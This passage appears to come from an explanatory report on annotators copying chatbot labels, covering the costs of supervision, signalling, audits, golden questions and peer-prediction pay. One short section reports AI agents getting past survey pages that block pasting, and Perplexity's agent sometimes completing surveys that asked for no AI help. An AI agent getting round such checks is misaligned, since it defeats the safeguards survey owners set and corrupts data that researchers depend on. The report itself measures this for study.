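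The basic fee for the later ARC-AGI-3 sessions, $115–140, gives a rough price for supervised labels. If each comparison takes ten minutes, one person can make nine in a session, at $13–16 each. An unsupervised comparison costs about $8 at the median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The table shows the cost, at these prices, of a test of 1,000 comparisons and of a training set the size of the public Anthropic dataset that Wu used.

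| | 1,000 test comparisons | 160,800 training comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | $8,300 | $1.3 million |
| Supervised | $13,000–16,000 | $2.1–2.5 million |

Supervision adds $4,000–7,000 to the cost of the test and $0.7–1.2 million to the cost of the training data. These figures exclude the room, the supervisors and any vendor's fee. A test that needed lawyers at $400 an hour would cost about $67,000 before any supervision. Even so, a developer that spends $500,000 on a fairly small batch of training labels can afford a trusted test.

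A small trusted sample can also be more useful than a large contaminated one. In the AI judge example, 10,000 labels with 30% copied would put the judge's agreement with people at 77.5%, give or take one point. Collecting more labels of the same kind would shrink the margin without correcting the error. A sample of 300 careful labels would put agreement at around 70%, give or take five points, which is enough to show that something is wrong with the larger set.

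A small set of trusted human labels can correct a larger set from an AI judge. The correction that Xia and colleagues use in training is closely related to a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which also works for evaluations. Suppose an AI judge picks model A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On a random 300 of them, the judge picks A 61% of the time and trusted people pick it 53% of the time. The judge is overrating A by about eight points, so subtracting eight from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

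People an evaluator knows may also do better work for reasons unrelated to copying. METR asked outside contractors and the staff who maintained its code to score solutions to programming problems. The correlation between scores was 88–91% for the staff and 50–60% for the contractors, and the staff took less than half as long.

Supervised testing is harder to sustain when a developer wants to rank models, because people have to compare the new answers each new model produces. It also limits who can take part. Staff and people who can travel to a test centre in San Francisco are well placed to notice that a chatbot has invented a statute, but they are a poor sample of the public in other countries. To learn what people in those countries prefer, a developer will still have to rely largely on annotators it cannot watch.

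## Selecting annotators and discouraging AI use

A buyer that cannot watch annotators work can try to choose careful ones in advance, or make copying less attractive to the ones it has. AI has weakened both approaches, though some kinds of evidence about an annotator remain much more reliable than others.

### When a test or a signal works

Economists distinguish two ways of sorting good sellers from bad. In screening, the buyer moves first, by setting a test or offering a choice of terms. A vendor might let annotators choose between a low rate with no checks and a high rate that they forfeit if a later check finds copied work. If the check is reliable, careful annotators pick the high rate and copiers pick the low one. In signalling, the seller moves first and shows the buyer something that took money or effort, such as a degree or a well-researched application. The economist Michael Spence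 argued in 1973 that a signal separates good sellers from bad only if it takes the good ones less money or effort, because otherwise the bad sellers will send it whenever the good ones do.

That condition is enough only if both groups gain equally from being chosen, but copiers gain more. In the running example, a careful annotator makes $0.50 on a $1.50 label and a copier makes $1.45, so a contract for 200 labels is worth $100 to the careful annotator and $290 to the copier. Suppose the vendor asks applicants to write sample critiques first. Each sample takes $10 worth of time for a careful annotator and $40 worth for a would-be copier, who finds the work harder. If the test has eight samples, careful annotators apply because it costs them $80, which is less than the contract is worth to them, while copiers don't apply because it would cost them $320, which is more than they would gain.

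If everyone drafts the samples with a chatbot, each one costs a careful applicant $2 and a copier $3. To keep copiers out, the vendor would have to ask for 97 samples, which would cost careful applicants $194 for a contract worth $100. No test length works any more, because a sample has to cost a copier at least 2.9 times what it costs a careful applicant, and AI has cut that ratio from 4 to 1.5.

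*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which AI saves weaker applicants the most effort. Sometimes strong and weak applicants send the same application, and the employer learns nothing from it. Even when strong applicants still stand out, they may have to produce so much more that the extra work outweighs the time AI saves. Employers in the model can also ask for evidence that AI replaces less easily, such as a supervised work trial. Requiring more of this evidence can backfire, because the company that sells the AI may switch from serving strong applicants to serving weak ones. This risk seems unlikely to matter for annotation, since applicants for such work are a tiny part of any chatbot's market.

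A more serious limitation is that the example assumes only people who find the work hard will copy. A skilled annotator who copies to save ten minutes on a label can still pass any test of skill. Selection therefore works better against adverse selection than against moral hazard.

### Written applications

The best evidence of AI weakening a signal comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application had an asking price and a short written proposal. They used an AI model to score the proposals, mainly on how closely they addressed the specific job. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about 90 seconds before ChatGPT.

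In that period, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved the applicant's chances as much as a $26 cut in the asking price, which averaged $149. This weight was justified because applicants who spent longer on their proposals wrote better ones and were more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement had the effect of only a $15 price cut, and a proposal's quality no longer predicted how well the job would go. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

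Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals convey nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost work once employers could compare little except price, much as careful annotators do in the lemons model. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able workers. The simulation describes an extreme case, since real proposals still conveyed some information.

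The effects in the real market were milder. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than 5 million applications on the same site in the months around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most. But the researchers found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch.

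Experiments elsewhere also suggest that AI removes only some of the information in applications. In one by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, summarised by Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weak applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters cared less about. It also estimates that hiring becomes less efficient. An annotation vendor can still learn something from a written application, but much less than it could in 2022.

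### Tests, degrees and interviews

A qualification test that applicants take at home has the same weakness. Chatbots do best on questions with known answers, which are also the easiest for a vendor to mark. Supervision makes the test harder for bad applicants than for good ones again, but it is expensive for short contracts. Participants in the supervised sessions for ARC-AGI-3 each received at least $115, which is more than a third of the $300 that the 200 labels in the example would cost. A vendor has more reason to supervise the test when it expects to employ the applicant for months.

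AI has not made a law degree easier to earn, but requiring one only helps if the vendor verifies it, and a former manager at Scale AI said nobody did. Some characteristics are harder to verify than a degree. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) used 321 people on Prolific to judge how distressed the writers of Reddit posts were. The study relied on people's descriptions of themselves to find veterans to judge veterans' posts and mothers to judge mothers' posts. People could already lie about this without AI, but a chatbot can now help an impostor answer follow-up questions convincingly.

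Interviews fall in between. An in-person interview is difficult to fake, but a remote applicant may be able to read a chatbot's replies from another screen. When the interviewer is an AI system, as it was for Katya at Mercor, no person is there to notice a strange pause. Asking applicants to explain choices they made in their earlier work should make it harder to rely on a chatbot, at least if they did that work themselves.

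### Verified accounts for sale

An identity check can confirm that an account belongs to a real person in Spain, but not who uses it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in annotator accounts, run through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Members of these groups mentioned Outlier more often than any other platform. Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, pays people according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone in a poorer country.

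The reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in their name. He disguised his location and began the registration, and Outlier's verification message arrived on the Spanish phone. The reporters stopped when the system asked for a photo of their identity card. The man said he set up ten such accounts a day.

Other owners rent their accounts out. When the reporters advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, six people in Kenya replied. One said that the Canadian owner of another account gave him 50%. Both sides gain from such a deal. One seller claimed to have an account that paid $35 an hour. With a 40% share, a worker on that account would get $14 an hour, and the owner would get $21 without working.

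The documents in this story were real, so nobody needed AI to fake an identity. A rented account doesn't necessarily produce copied labels, either. One of the Kenyan workers said he kept his access by submitting good work, and he may well have been more careful than the owner would have been. But the buyer no longer knows whose judgement it is getting, which matters if it asked for Spanish speakers or for the views of Canadians. Splitting the pay also changes the incentive to copy. A worker who receives 40% of the $1.50 paid for a label gets $0.60, so careful work is worthwhile only if they value the time it takes at less than $0.60.

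A market in accounts also weakens the threat of dismissal, since a banned copier can look for another account. Finding one may not be easy, though. The reporters paid a seller $100 for an account he had first offered at $70, but he then demanded another $50 and never delivered the account. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts, but it did not say directly whether it could be certain who was doing the work. Repeating the identity check at random times would make renting less convenient, because the account's owner would have to be available whenever the renter was working.

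### Work history and ratings

As cover letters lost value, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' records, which can take years to build and which AI can't write in seconds. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and a reply from the employer rose by 22%. Reputation did help predict which workers would finish a job with five stars, but Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also favours established workers over newcomers, even careful ones.

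Annotation platforms usually track a worker's approval rate, the share of past tasks that buyers accepted. An annotator can earn a perfect rate by copying from a chatbot if buyers approve the work, as they did in all 60 cases of prohibited AI use that Sehgal and colleagues identified. Xu and Malkin recruited from Prolific and Mechanical Turk and accepted only people with approval rates above 98%, but still suspected most of the Mechanical Turk group of using AI.

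Researchers still use such filters. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) required an approval rate above 95% and at least five seconds on each task. Someone who copies answers can easily meet both requirements. These thresholds probably remove some people who click at random, but they were not designed to catch someone who submits plausible work.

### The 2023 prevention experiment

Buyers can also try to discourage people they have already hired from using AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested two ways to do this in the follow-up to their Prolific study of medical summaries. On 23 July 2023 they randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups. All the workers summarised the same kind of abstract and were paid £10 an hour.

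The groups differed in their instructions about AI and in how easily they could use AI on the page. Some workers had no instructions about AI. Some were discouraged indirectly, by a request to use their own words and give the "best human generated responses possible". Others were told directly not to use ChatGPT or similar tools and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. In each case, a third of the workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, a third saw it as an image, which they could not copy as text, and a third could not copy or paste. The table shows the percentage of summaries that the researchers' classifier estimated to be AI-written.

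| | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Indirect request | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Direct request | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

With about 80 people in each group, the margins of error are roughly 4 to 7 points. On average across the table, the direct request lowered AI use by about 6 points, the image by 8 and the block on pasting by 7. The indirect request had no statistically significant effect. Combining the direct request with the image cut AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. If labels in the running example followed the same pattern, the price would rise from $1.14 to $1.29, and a careful annotator's gain would double from $0.14 to $0.29.

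Used alone, the direct request seems to have reduced admissions of AI use more than AI use itself. The share of people who said they had used AI fell from 16% to 3%, while the classifier's estimate fell by less than four points.

The direct request may also have made honest work worse. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, the share of key terms kept was 6.2% lower in the group that got the request. Perhaps people became nervous about repeating the abstract's own wording. Or the classifier may have missed some AI-written summaries in the other groups, which would have raised the average there. The difference was the only significant result among eight such comparisons, so it could also be chance.

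Veselovsky and colleagues warn that blocking pasting removes evidence of AI use, and their results also show this. They found no near-certain traces of ChatGPT in the group that received the direct request and could not paste, although the classifier still estimated AI use at 16%. One of the two traces they looked for was formatting in pasted text, which nobody in that group could leave.

### Obstacles and requests since 2023

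The obstacles are much weaker now. Veselovsky and colleagues already noted that chatbots were learning to read images and that some tools worked on selected text without copying. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested AI agents on a survey page that blocked pasting. Perplexity's agent got stuck every time, but Claude's completed 18 of 30 attempts.

Asking the agents not to take part worked better. When the page included a request to answer without AI help, Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts. Perplexity's finished 7 of 30, each time choosing the option that said it could not guarantee it would avoid using AI. Gemini's refused every survey, with or without the request. But someone whose agent refuses can still paste the questions into an ordinary chatbot.

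The same request had an uncertain effect on people. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by 4 of 50 Prolific participants who received no request, and by none of 50 who were asked to agree not to use AI. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Xu and Malkin tried disabling copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk instead. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, far fewer than without the block, but 29.4% gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to an open-ended question. A buyer may gain nothing if the block makes people answer at random instead of copying from AI, since a copied label is usually worth more than a random one. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to keep allowing pasting and record it.

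Researchers still rely mostly on mild measures. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* surveyed researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-generated answers in their own data. Of those 44, 31 had taken precautions beforehand. About two-thirds of the 31 had warned workers about AI use, a third had disabled copying and pasting, and a fifth had added puzzles to keep out bots. The survey cannot show how well these precautions worked, because researchers whose precautions succeeded would have had no AI-generated answers to notice.

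Some recent studies limit how much each person does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) capped each task at 20 texts to keep people from tiring, and excluded those who failed attention checks. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), each of 599 annotators on Prolific could label only six examples. Such a cap works well against heavy copiers, since each can spoil only six of about 3,600 labels. But annotators who can never return have no reputation to protect, and six labels are far too few to tell whether someone is careful.

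### Permitting AI under stated rules

A buyer can avoid some of these problems by permitting AI and saying how annotators may use it. Of the 120 researchers who gave a view in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 14 said crowd workers should never use AI. About half accepted it for some purposes, most often correcting grammar. The paper recommends giving workers concrete examples of allowed and forbidden uses, and asking them which tool they used and what they used it for.

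Liu and colleagues' rules for Skywork's annotators go further and make some tools compulsory. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts, and for programming questions they had an AI model run the code.

*PrivacyAlign* instead controls when annotators see an AI's analysis. Its annotators compared two answers from an AI assistant, looking for private information that it should not have shared. They chose the better answer and explained why, then saw the analysis and could revise their work. This protects the first judgement from the kind of influence that Schroeder and colleagues measured, while still letting annotators use the analysis to catch something they had missed. A buyer who kept both versions could also see how often the analysis changed people's minds. The design does not stop annotators from consulting their own chatbot before making the first judgement.

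Allowing AI use mainly helps annotators who use it to do better work. They no longer have to hide it, and the buyer learns how they reached their labels. Annotators who simply copy a chatbot's labels have little reason to say so, because a buyer who knew would pay no more than the $0.05 it costs to get a label from the chatbot directly. If the buyer promised full price to anyone who disclosed their AI use, it would encourage everyone to copy.

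### Who bears the costs

On the earlier figures, supervision raises the price buyers pay for a comparison from about $8 to at least $13. Some buyers prefer to employ a small team of their own. One researcher in the survey described working with an in-house group and checking its answers at random. An employer knows who its staff are and can see them at work, but it must also pay them in weeks when there is little to do. Vendors now pass that cost to contractors by cancelling projects without notice.

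Cheaper forms of supervision shift more of the burden to annotators. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams, and screen recording as a last resort. Both intrude on people working from home, and neither detects a second device. Showing text as an image excludes some people who use screen readers. Unpaid entry tests cost the vendor almost nothing, but each careful applicant in the example gives up time worth $80.

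The worst harm is to careful annotators whom a buyer wrongly accuses of using AI. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated answers, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. They most often relied on AI-like style and unusually quick work, both of which also occur in honest answers. A rejection can also affect later jobs. A worker with 100 approved tasks falls below a 98% approval rate after three rejections and can no longer see studies that require that rate.

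Wrongly rejecting careful annotators also undermines selection by giving them less reason to apply. In the example, taking the eight-sample test costs a careful annotator $80 and passing is worth $100, for a net gain of $20. If the vendor mistakenly rejects one careful applicant in five, the expected gain from applying falls to 0.8 × $100 − $80 = $0. At any higher error rate, careful annotators do better by not applying.

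## Spot audits and pay

A buyer or vendor can discourage copying with spot audits, in which someone closely examines a random sample of an annotator's finished work. The annotator can't predict which labels the auditor will pick, so every copied label carries some risk of being caught.

### When copying stops paying

Let a be the share of labels that the auditor examines. Let d be the chance that the auditor condemns a copied label after examining it, and f the chance that the auditor wrongly condemns a careful one. Let L be what the annotator loses each time. Penalties then cost an annotator a × d × L on average for a copied label and a × f × L for a careful one. Copying doesn't pay if the difference is at least as large as the effort it saves:

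a(d − f)L ≥ effort saved

In the running example, copying saves the annotator $0.95 a label. Suppose the auditor rejects 60% of the copied labels they check and 5% of the careful ones, and each rejection costs the annotator $50. The audit rate must then be at least 0.95 / (0.55 × 50), or about 3.5%, to remove the incentive to copy.

If the annotator loses only the fee for the rejected label, say $1.10, no audit rate makes copying unprofitable. Even if the auditor examined every label, copying would add only 0.55 × $1.10 = $0.61 to the average penalty, less than the $0.95 it saves.

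Long written work is an exception, because a software classifier can check all of it cheaply. At the 97% detection rate in Desai and colleagues' test, a copier would lose an average of $1.07 of a $1.10 fee, so refusing to pay for flagged work is enough to deter copying. If annotators disguise the text and the classifier catches only 75% of it, the average loss falls to about $0.83 and copying becomes profitable again.

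For preference labels, the annotator needs to have more at stake than one fee, usually future work. At a price of $1.50, a careful annotator gains $0.50 a label, so the prospect of 100 more labels is worth $50. The necessary audit rate is then 3.5%, which comes to $0.35 a label if each audit costs $10. But if copying by others has pushed the price down to $1.11, those 100 labels are worth only $11, and the necessary audit rate rises to about 16%. Audits then cost about $1.57 a label, more than a careful label is worth. Audits are therefore much cheaper while careful work still pays well, and a vendor that waits until prices have fallen may no longer be able to afford them.

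Annotators also have little to lose if a project may end after two days, or if they can easily get another account. A vendor could give them more to lose by holding back part of their pay until the project ends, but a dishonest vendor could then reject good work to keep the money.

### What audits cost careful annotators

At an audit rate of 3.5%, an auditor checks 3.5 of the 100 labels a careful annotator makes each day. The auditor wrongly condemns 5% of those, or about one every six days. If each verdict costs the annotator $50, the average cost is nearly $0.09 a label. That is a sixth of the careful annotator's gain at a price of $1.50 and most of it at $1.11. If a single verdict meant dismissal, careful annotators would be dismissed after about a week on average.

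A vendor can avoid most of these mistakes by waiting for several audit results before it acts. Suppose it reviews each annotator after ten audits, which takes just under three days at this rate, and dismisses anyone with four or more rejected labels. Someone who copies everything fails 95% of these reviews, while a careful annotator fails about one in a thousand.

But there is now only one decision for every 286 labels, and copying all of them saves the annotator $271. Dismissal has to cost the annotator about $290, instead of $50, to outweigh that. Pooling also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to one another. If the auditor always mistakes an annotator's formal English for machine writing, that annotator will fail repeatedly, however careful the work is.

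### Checking against an expert

The simplest way to audit a preference label is to have an expert judge the same two answers. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels the expert must check to tell a fully careful annotator from one who, for example, chooses at random for a fifth of the labels. They used four public preference datasets and took reward models' predictions as a proxy for the share of people who would choose each answer.

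On three of the datasets, the expert had to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to make mistakes reasonably rare. These figures are optimistic because they are based on an expert who knows the population's true preferences. On the fourth dataset, where one answer was usually clearly better, far fewer checks were enough.

Someone who makes 1,000 labels a week would therefore need a few hundred checked for a reliable weekly assessment. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, and would then need a way to assess them.

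Their formula for agreement shows why the numbers are so high:

chance of agreeing with the expert = (1 + c̄η) / 2

Here η is the share of labels the annotator makes carefully (the rest are coin tosses), and c̄ measures how strongly the annotator and the expert tend to prefer the same answer. For a single comparison, c̄ is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the chances that a careful annotator and the expert choose answer A. If both are 90%, c̄ is 0.64 and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If both are 60%, c̄ is 0.04 and they agree only 52% of the time.

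On comparisons that close, a labeler who tosses a coin for a fifth of the labels still agrees with the expert 51.6% of the time. The expert would have to check about 62,500 labels for the difference to reach twice the standard error.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper check, which is to show annotators some comparisons twice and see whether they give the same answer. The formula is

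chance of repeating the answer = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a careful annotator gives a different answer 5% of the time and so repeats the first one 95% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for a fifth of the labels repeats 86%, and someone who tosses a coin for all of them repeats 50%. About 60 repeated comparisons are enough to make the difference between 95% and 86% twice the standard error.

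Comparing annotators only with themselves requires no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. But the buyer has to pay for the duplicate items and space them out so that annotators don't just remember their earlier answers.

The method depends on careful annotators being consistent. In some of their simulations, Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02, meaning a careful annotator changes only one answer in a hundred. That looks too optimistic, given how often scores in PRISM differed for prompts that meant much the same thing. If careful annotators change 15% of their answers, the buyer needs about 140 repeats instead of 60, which is still manageable for an annotator who makes 1,000 labels a week.

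### Choosing golden questions

Golden questions need known answers, which most comparisons lack, but some comparisons are so one-sided that nearly everyone would agree on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, look for these. They argue that a golden question should have an answer that is certain, because otherwise a wrong answer may just reflect different tastes. It should also resemble the ordinary tasks, or annotators will recognise it and take care only on that question. Four of the five researchers also wrote the paper on expert checks and repeated questions.

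Their selection method uses a reward model to estimate, for each comparison, the probability that people prefer answer A. It then picks the comparisons where that probability is furthest from 50%, and human experts can remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

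The researchers tried the method on 90 Prolific workers, who chose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions. For half the workers these looked like ordinary comparisons, and for the other half they included an instruction to pick a particular answer. The researchers promised everyone a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both golden questions right.

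| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, both golden answers right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good and bad annotators slightly better, by 11 points compared with 7. With only 45 people in each group and seven comparisons each, chance could easily explain that difference. The experiment also doesn't show that golden questions make people work harder, because both groups had the same bonus and no group went without one.

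### Bonuses and pay by score

A vendor that can measure quality can tie pay to it. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts. Under a bonus contract, annotators get a base payment, plus a fixed bonus if their checked labels reach a pass mark. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checked labels that pass.

A contract's shortfall is the gap between the buyer's result and the result it could get if it saw quality directly. As the number of checked labels n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter with linear pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus. No contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than linear pay. These are rates of improvement, so a bonus could still do better when n is small.

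Bonuses improve more slowly because annotators reduce their effort until their work is close to the pass mark. Someone whose work is well above the mark will almost certainly get the bonus, so further effort earns nothing. More checks make the result more predictable, so annotators can aim closer to the mark with little risk of losing the bonus.

Because dismissal costs an annotator $290, the review of ten audited labels makes copying every label unprofitable, but it doesn't deter partial copying. An annotator who copies 30% of the labels saves about $81 per review period and fails only 15% of the reviews, for an average loss of about $43, and so ends up $38 ahead of a careful one.

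A penalty of $50 for each condemned label removes this opportunity, because every copied label adds the same amount to the expected penalty. At $1.50 a label, annotators earn $429 between reviews. Someone who copied everything would lose about $300 of that. A careful annotator would lose $25 on average, but could lose $100 or more in an unlucky period.

Such variation matters because most people dislike unpredictable pay and want to be compensated for it, which causes the shortfall in Liu and colleagues' model. If annotators didn't mind risk, linear pay could achieve the ideal result with any number of checks. But the golden-question paper mentions that linear pay, unlike a pass mark, gives the buyer no clear minimum standard.

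Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that a vendor usually can't make up for fewer audits with harsher penalties, because pay can't go below zero. In the running example, auditing a tenth as many labels would require a penalty of about $500, more than the annotator earns between reviews.

### The same checks against a chatbot

Expert checks, repeated questions and golden questions all work well in these models partly because lazy annotators are assumed to answer at random. Liu and colleagues did not test the checks on people who copy from a chatbot in either paper, but their formulas suggest that copiers would often pass.

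Suppose 60% of people prefer one of the answers in each ordinary comparison, and a chatbot picks that answer 98% of the time. A copier then agrees with an expert more often than a careful annotator does, because the chatbot almost always picks the majority's answer and a careful annotator often doesn't. The copier also usually gives the same answer when a question is repeated, because the chatbot does. The table compares the three kinds of annotator, assuming that careful annotators get 95% of golden questions right and give the same answer to 95% of repeated questions.

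| Check | Careful | Coin-tosser | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the expert | 52% | 50% | 60% |
| Repeats the same answer | 95% | 50% | 96% |
| Answers golden questions correctly | 95% | 50% | 98% |

A vendor that based bonuses on any of these scores would pay copiers at least as much as careful annotators. The golden questions are especially easy for copiers because the selection method picks comparisons that an AI is almost certain about. In the Prolific experiment, a reward model gave each golden answer a probability above 99.99%.

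Expert checks are more useful when the chatbot disagrees with people. If it picked the less popular answer 98% of the time, the copier would agree with the expert only 40% of the time, and a few hundred checks would expose the copying. Copying also does the most harm to a reward model when the chatbot disagrees with people. But the chatbot may side with most people on some topics and against them on others, so the copier's overall agreement with the expert looks normal. The vendor would then have to run enough checks on each topic to compare agreement separately.

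Paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025) about people who review an AI's work, such as annotators who correct labels suggested by a model. If the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer who accepts all its answers is rarely wrong either, so careful checking earns little extra.

Suppose careful review costs the annotator $0.95 in effort and catches every mistake, and the buyer pays a bonus for each correct label. If the AI is wrong on 20% of labels, the bonus must be at least 0.95 / 0.20 = $4.75 to make careful review worthwhile. The minimum rises to $19 at a 5% error rate and $95 at 1%. The paper proposes a scheme called sentinel auditing, whose incentives depend on how often the buyer audits, not on how accurate the AI is. An ordinary spot audit has the same advantage if the auditor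 can tell how the annotator worked as well as whether the label is right.

### Spot checks or comparison with peers

Peer prediction pays annotators for agreeing with one another. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that it can make matters worse, even though it looks cheaper than auditing because nobody has to supply a correct answer. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who reversed preference labels at random.) The paper's main example is students grading one another's essays. Judging an argument takes work, but anyone can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. If everybody grades by appearance, they agree with one another and earn full rewards.

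Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for any scheme that relies only on the graders' reports and has no prior information about how their judgements are related. Graders may agree because they all read the essay or because they all glanced at it, and such a scheme can't distinguish the two. Annotators can take a similar shortcut by using the same chatbot.

The researchers then suppose that teaching assistants can grade a few of the essays reliably. A student whose grade is checked earns a reward for matching the assistant. For unchecked grades, the teacher can either pay a flat amount or pay for agreement with other students. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every peer-prediction scheme of this kind they knew of, paying for agreement requires at least as many checks as paying a flat amount, even though it uses more information.

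The earlier agreement figures show why. Two careful annotators agreed on 82% of tasks, two copiers on 90.5%, and a careful annotator and a copier on 64%. Suppose a spot check pays $20 for matching a trusted careful person. Being careful then raises the chance of a match from 64% to 82%, which is worth $3.60 per check. If unchecked labels earn flat pay, the buyer must check 26% of labels (0.95 / 3.60) to make up for the $0.95 of extra effort each label takes.

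Now suppose the buyer uses peer prediction, paying $2 for each unchecked label that matches a peer's, and everyone else is copying. An annotator who starts to work carefully agrees with peers less often and loses $0.53 on each unchecked label, on top of the extra effort. The buyer must now check 36% of labels to make the switch worthwhile. The checks have to make up for the lost pay, a loss that doesn't arise under flat pay because an annotator's pay there doesn't depend on what the others do.

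This calculation of the checking rate has the same form as the deterrence condition, with a lost reward in place of a penalty. In both, if the shortcut tracked quality perfectly, no amount of checking would make people put in effort. Gao and colleagues add that the buyer wouldn't want them to in that case.

Their model treats rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades but not for wages. In the example with flat pay, careful annotators would earn an average of $4.33 a label from spot checks alone, almost three times what the label is worth. A buyer would have to rely more on penalties, or find an audit that separates careful and copied labels by more than 18 points.

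Xu and colleagues say they "refute, or at least qualify" the paper's subtitle, *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*. They rate each peer-prediction method by the share of tasks one would have to check against the right answers to motivate annotators equally well. In their simulation of 50 annotators doing moderately careful work, paying annotators simply for agreeing with each other worked as well as checking more than 60% of tasks. Some more elaborate methods worked only as well as checking slightly less than 50%.

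They trace the disagreement to three assumptions in the earlier paper. It added up rewards task by task, but prizes for ranking above other annotators can motivate people more cheaply. It fixed the size of the rewards, but a buyer could check less often and offer larger ones. It also assumed that people who make no effort all see exactly the same thing.

The first two objections are persuasive, but the third matters less now that annotators can ask the same chatbot. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, people who made no effort answered at random, so the high ratings for simple agreement don't apply to annotators who copy. The researchers accept that shared signals that take little effort to observe remain a strong argument against peer prediction. For example, they say annotators find it easier to judge whether a chatbot sounds authoritative than whether it is right. A later version of the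 2016 paper, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, dropped the subtitle.

Zhang and colleagues' method partly addresses this problem by giving no credit for agreement that a chatbot predicts. But they conclude that catching people who blend their own judgement with the chatbot's may require a lot of checking against trusted answers.

### Asking for reasons

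An auditor could ask annotators to explain their labels, as well as checking whether the labels are right. In the deposit example, someone who chose answer A could say that the statute in answer B doesn't exist and show where they looked it up. A copier may not have read either answer. But if the question arrives by email, the copier can paste it into the same chatbot and return a good explanation. So the auditor would have to ask soon after the annotator submits the label, in a live conversation with follow-up questions.

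Careful annotators might do badly in such conversations, since Wu's participants rarely objected when the page showed them the wrong answer as their own. A careful annotator who has compared 100 pairs of answers that day may not remember why one answer won, while a copier who quickly reads both answers during the call may be able to improvise an equally good explanation. If the auditor condemns 60% of copiers but also 40% of careful annotators, the audit rate in the running example has to rise from 3.5% to 9.5%, and careful annotators face more than 20 times as many wrongful verdicts.

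Evidence that annotators produce while they work is probably more reliable than their memory. A vendor could require them to link any source they consulted, or to mark the sentence that decided their choice. A chatbot can supply both, but an auditor can check whether the source exists and supports the choice. This evidence suits factual questions much better than questions of tone, and it makes every label take longer. It also can't show whether a person or a chatbot checked the facts, though that may not matter to a buyer who cares only about accuracy.

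### Questions on which people and AI differ

Golden questions would catch annotators who copy a chatbot's answers if the chatbot usually got those questions wrong. A buyer could look for comparisons on which trusted people nearly always choose one response and popular chatbots nearly always choose the other. Suppose careful annotators answer such questions correctly 90% of the time and copiers 10%. If the pass mark is three out of five, 99% of careful annotators pass and 99% of copiers fail. Partial copying takes more questions to detect. Out of 20 questions, a careful annotator gets 18 right on average, and someone who copies 30% of the time gets about 13.

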